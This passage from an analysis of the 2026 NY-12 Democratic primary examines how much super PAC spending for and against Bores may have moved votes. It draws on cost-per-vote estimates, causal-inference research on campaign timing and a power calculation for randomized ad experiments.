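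The cost per vote also varies widely between races. Smith pointed to the 2026 Democratic Senate primary in Iowa, where a super PAC spent about $10 million for Josh Turek. Turek went from about 15 points behind Zach Wahls in the polls to 20 points ahead, and won by about 25. Smith estimated that the money changed the margin by 75,000 votes, at a cost of roughly $130 per vote, then raised the cost to $200 to allow for other causes.

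At $200 a vote, Think Big's $8.15 million would have moved the margin in NY-12 by about 41,000 votes, more than Bores got in total. But Smith said that Manhattan was very different and that ads there cost much more. His Iowa estimate also relies on a before-and-after comparison, as does the claim that Bores rose because Leading the Future attacked him. Still, a 35-point swing is hard to dismiss, and it weakens the assumption that heavy spending in a primary never does much.

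### Why nobody can isolate the effect

Because there was only one race and the ads reached every part of the district, the only possible comparisons are over time. These would work best if only one thing had changed at a time.

The closest thing to such a change came in late April, when Think Big slowed its advertising. Politico reported on 19 May that the group had recently resumed advertising and booked $350,000 of ads for the month. If the attacks were hurting Bores, he should have recovered during the lull. His position against Lasher did improve, from nine points behind in Honan's April poll to between two behind and four ahead in the May polls.

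But groups supporting Bores booked about $2 million of television ads for May, so their spending surged almost as soon as the attacks eased. Different firms also conducted the April and May polls. The improvement could have come from the lull in attacks, the new ads or the change of pollster, and Honan's poll was an outlier.

Political groups also react to polls, which makes it even harder to work backward from the dates. Blackwell (2013) explains this problem in *A Framework for Dynamic Causal Inference in Political Science*. If a group attacks hardest when its target is rising in the polls, someone who compares spending with results will find that heavily attacked candidates do well, and may wrongly conclude that attacks help them.

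Ignoring the polls biases the estimate of what the spending did, and so does the usual adjustment, which compares candidates who had the same poll numbers. If the March attacks lowered a candidate's April poll number, then treating that number as his starting point leaves out the harm those attacks had already done.

Blackwell dealt with this by adapting a medical statistics method that gives more weight to campaigns that behaved in ways their circumstances didn't predict. In his dissertation, *Essays in Political Methodology* (2012), he applied it to statewide elections from 2000 to 2006 and found that negative campaigning helped candidates who weren't incumbents.

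That finding has not held up under every method. *Optimal Balancing of Time-Dependent Confounders for Marginal Structural Models* (2018) reanalyzed part of his data with different weights and found no statistically significant cumulative effect. Some campaigns may also be more inclined to go negative from the start, for reasons that also affect their results. *Adjusting for Unmeasured Confounding in Marginal Structural Models with Propensity-Score Fixed Effects* (2021) shows that accounting for this can change the conclusion. These researchers had many elections to compare, but NY-12 is a single race with ten public polls.

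Bloomberg's money makes the timing even harder to interpret, because more than half of his super PAC's spending for Lasher came in the final weeks, when Think Big was also spending the most.

### What a donation to Bores was worth

Neyman tried to answer the narrower question of how much an extra donation would improve Bores's chances. He estimated that $85,000 given on the first day of the campaign would raise Bores's probability of winning by one percentage point, and that the same gain would take $105,000 later in 2025. He explicitly estimated how money would translate into votes, which hardly anyone else in this debate did.

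He began with the chance that a small number of votes would matter. He expected about 90,000 ballots and put the probability that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6 percent. He then assumed that a campaign could gain one vote for every $300 it spent, so 1,000 votes would cost $300,000:

$300,000 / 1.6 ≈ $190,000 for each percentage point

He argued that early donations were worth more than that because they help a candidate look serious and win endorsements. He counted first-day money as two and a half times as valuable, which lowered the cost to about $75,000. He then raised it to $85,000 because strong fundraising might provoke the tech industry's super PAC into spending more against Bores.

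The figure of $300 a vote is the weakest part of Neyman's calculation. He started from $100 a vote, for which he said he had no good source, and tripled it partly because advertising in New York is expensive. Michael Dickens rebuilt the calculation in *Epistemic spot check* and thought $300 was about right but very uncertain. His middle estimates for the cost of one percentage point ran from $36,000 to $380,000, compared with Neyman's $40,000 to $170,000 for launch day.

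Dickens also thought Neyman's 10 percent allowance for the super PAC's reaction was too low. Neyman had guessed that the super PAC might spend about $2 million if Bores's fundraising provoked it, and Think Big spent four times that. This doesn't prove the allowance was too low, because Leading the Future said it was attacking Bores over his law, and it might have spent just as much if he had raised less. And if the attacks won Bores more votes than they lost him, provoking them helped him, and Neyman should have made the allowance smaller.

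Smith estimated that a $3,500 donation was worth about 25 votes on launch day but only about four by June, near the end of the race, when it could no longer attract endorsements and there were many other ads. At that rate, Bores would have needed 1,076 more people to give the maximum, or about $3.8 million in total, to make up Lasher's margin.

That sounds affordable next to $19 million, but these estimates only apply to small additions. Neyman thought super PAC money was about a quarter as effective as early donations, which works out at roughly $600 a vote. Applied to all the outside money for Bores, that gives:

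$19.26 million / $600 ≈ 32,100 votes

At that rate, Bores, a sitting assemblyman who got 37,637 votes, would have got only about 5,500 without the outside groups. The average dollar must have had much less effect than that. Neyman warned that he was estimating the value of one more dollar, not claiming that $8.5 million would win the election. His estimate was a reasonable guide for someone deciding whether to give $3,500, but we can't use it to work out the effect of $27 million.

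### Records that could settle more of it

The best evidence would come from experiments in which the groups withheld their messages from some voters at random. If Think Big had sent no mail to a randomly chosen tenth of its mailing list, researchers could compare those households with the ones that got mail. Public First could have done the same with its texts and digital ads. Neither group has published such an experiment.

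That comparison would be fairly easy for turnout, because New York's voter records show who voted. Measuring persuasion would also require interviews, because the records don't show which candidate each person chose.

Those interviews would have to be numerous. Suppose the attacks lowered Bores's support from 36 percent to 34. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small, with the usual standard of statistical significance, a pollster would need about 8,900 people in each group:

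2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.35 × 0.65 / 0.02² ≈ 8,900

That is nearly 18,000 interviews in a primary in which 107,890 people voted.

A panel, in which pollsters interview the same voters several times, would need fewer people because it compares each voter's later choice with an earlier one. A panel that began in October 2025 would also have provided the missing baseline. It could have shown whether Bores's supporters left him after seeing the Palantir ads, and whether undecided voters who learned about the donors moved toward him. Without random assignment, though, it would still be hard to separate the ads' effect from the habits of people who see a lot of ads.

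Lists of who received mail and texts would help even if nobody had been left out at random. Campaigns usually pick recipients by age, address and voting history, so researchers could compare similar voters on either side of a cutoff, such as people just old enough to make the list and people slightly too young. Television ads would still be the hardest to study.
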